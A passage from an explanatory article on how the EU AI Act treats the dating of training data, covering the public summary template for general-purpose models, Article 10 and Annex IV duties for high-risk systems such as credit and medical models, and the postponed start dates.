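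The AI Office may also check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly. "Some data collected no later than 6 August 2026" would be an easy case to start with, because the template's instruction is to give a month and a year. But under the notice, providers only have to report details such as the period of collection if these are relevant and "practicable to obtain". OpenAI could hardly argue that it doesn't know when its own crawler was running, though a company that bought old crawls from someone else might have a better case.

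### Training data for high-risk systems

The public summary covers general-purpose models and, like California's law, leaves out most of the predictive models in the earlier sections. The AI Act deals with many of those in its rules for high-risk systems, which include programs that assess people's creditworthiness, evaluate job applicants or help the police estimate whether someone will reoffend, along with much medical software. A credit model or a European counterpart of COMPAS would normally be high-risk. Fraud detection is explicitly exempt from the credit category, and weather forecasting models and malware detectors don't normally fall under the high-risk rules.

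Article 10 requires providers to have suitable practices for the data they use to train, validate and test these systems. The practices must cover, among other things, how providers collect, label and update the data, where it comes from and what gaps it has. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. It must also reflect the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which people will use the system.

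The technical documentation described in Annex IV includes datasheets that cover the training data's origin, scope and main characteristics, how the provider obtained and selected the data, and how it was labelled. The provider must also keep test reports that are "dated and signed", but this explicit date requirement applies to the test and not to the data.

Neither text explicitly requires the dates of the training data, and Article 10's list of settings does not include time. But the other requirements seem to imply a date range. For example, a provider that offered the veterans' hospitals' kidney injury model in Europe would have to show that the patients in its training data represent today's patients, and an inspector could hardly accept this without knowing which years the data came from. It would also be odd to describe how a hospital collected its records without saying when.

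A requirement to date individual records is harder to derive from the text of Article 10. A provider could show that its training data as a whole resembles a recent sample of patients without dating each record, and this would satisfy the wording reasonably well. But the comparison could miss an error like the one in ProPublica's COMPAS data, which Barenstein found from the dates of individual scores. Article 10 also requires providers to examine their data for errors and biases, so they would be wise to keep the date of each record.

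The technical documentation goes to the authorities, not the public. This removes part of the trade secret problem, since a provider can give an inspector exact dates that it wouldn't publish. But patients, borrowers and defendants can't read the documentation, so they depend on the inspector to ask how old the data is.

These duties don't apply yet. Most were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for standalone systems such as credit models and August 2, 2028, for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their providers significantly change the design. A bank could therefore buy a credit model in 2027 and use it for years without the provider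 ever having to document the data under Article 10, provided the design doesn't change significantly.
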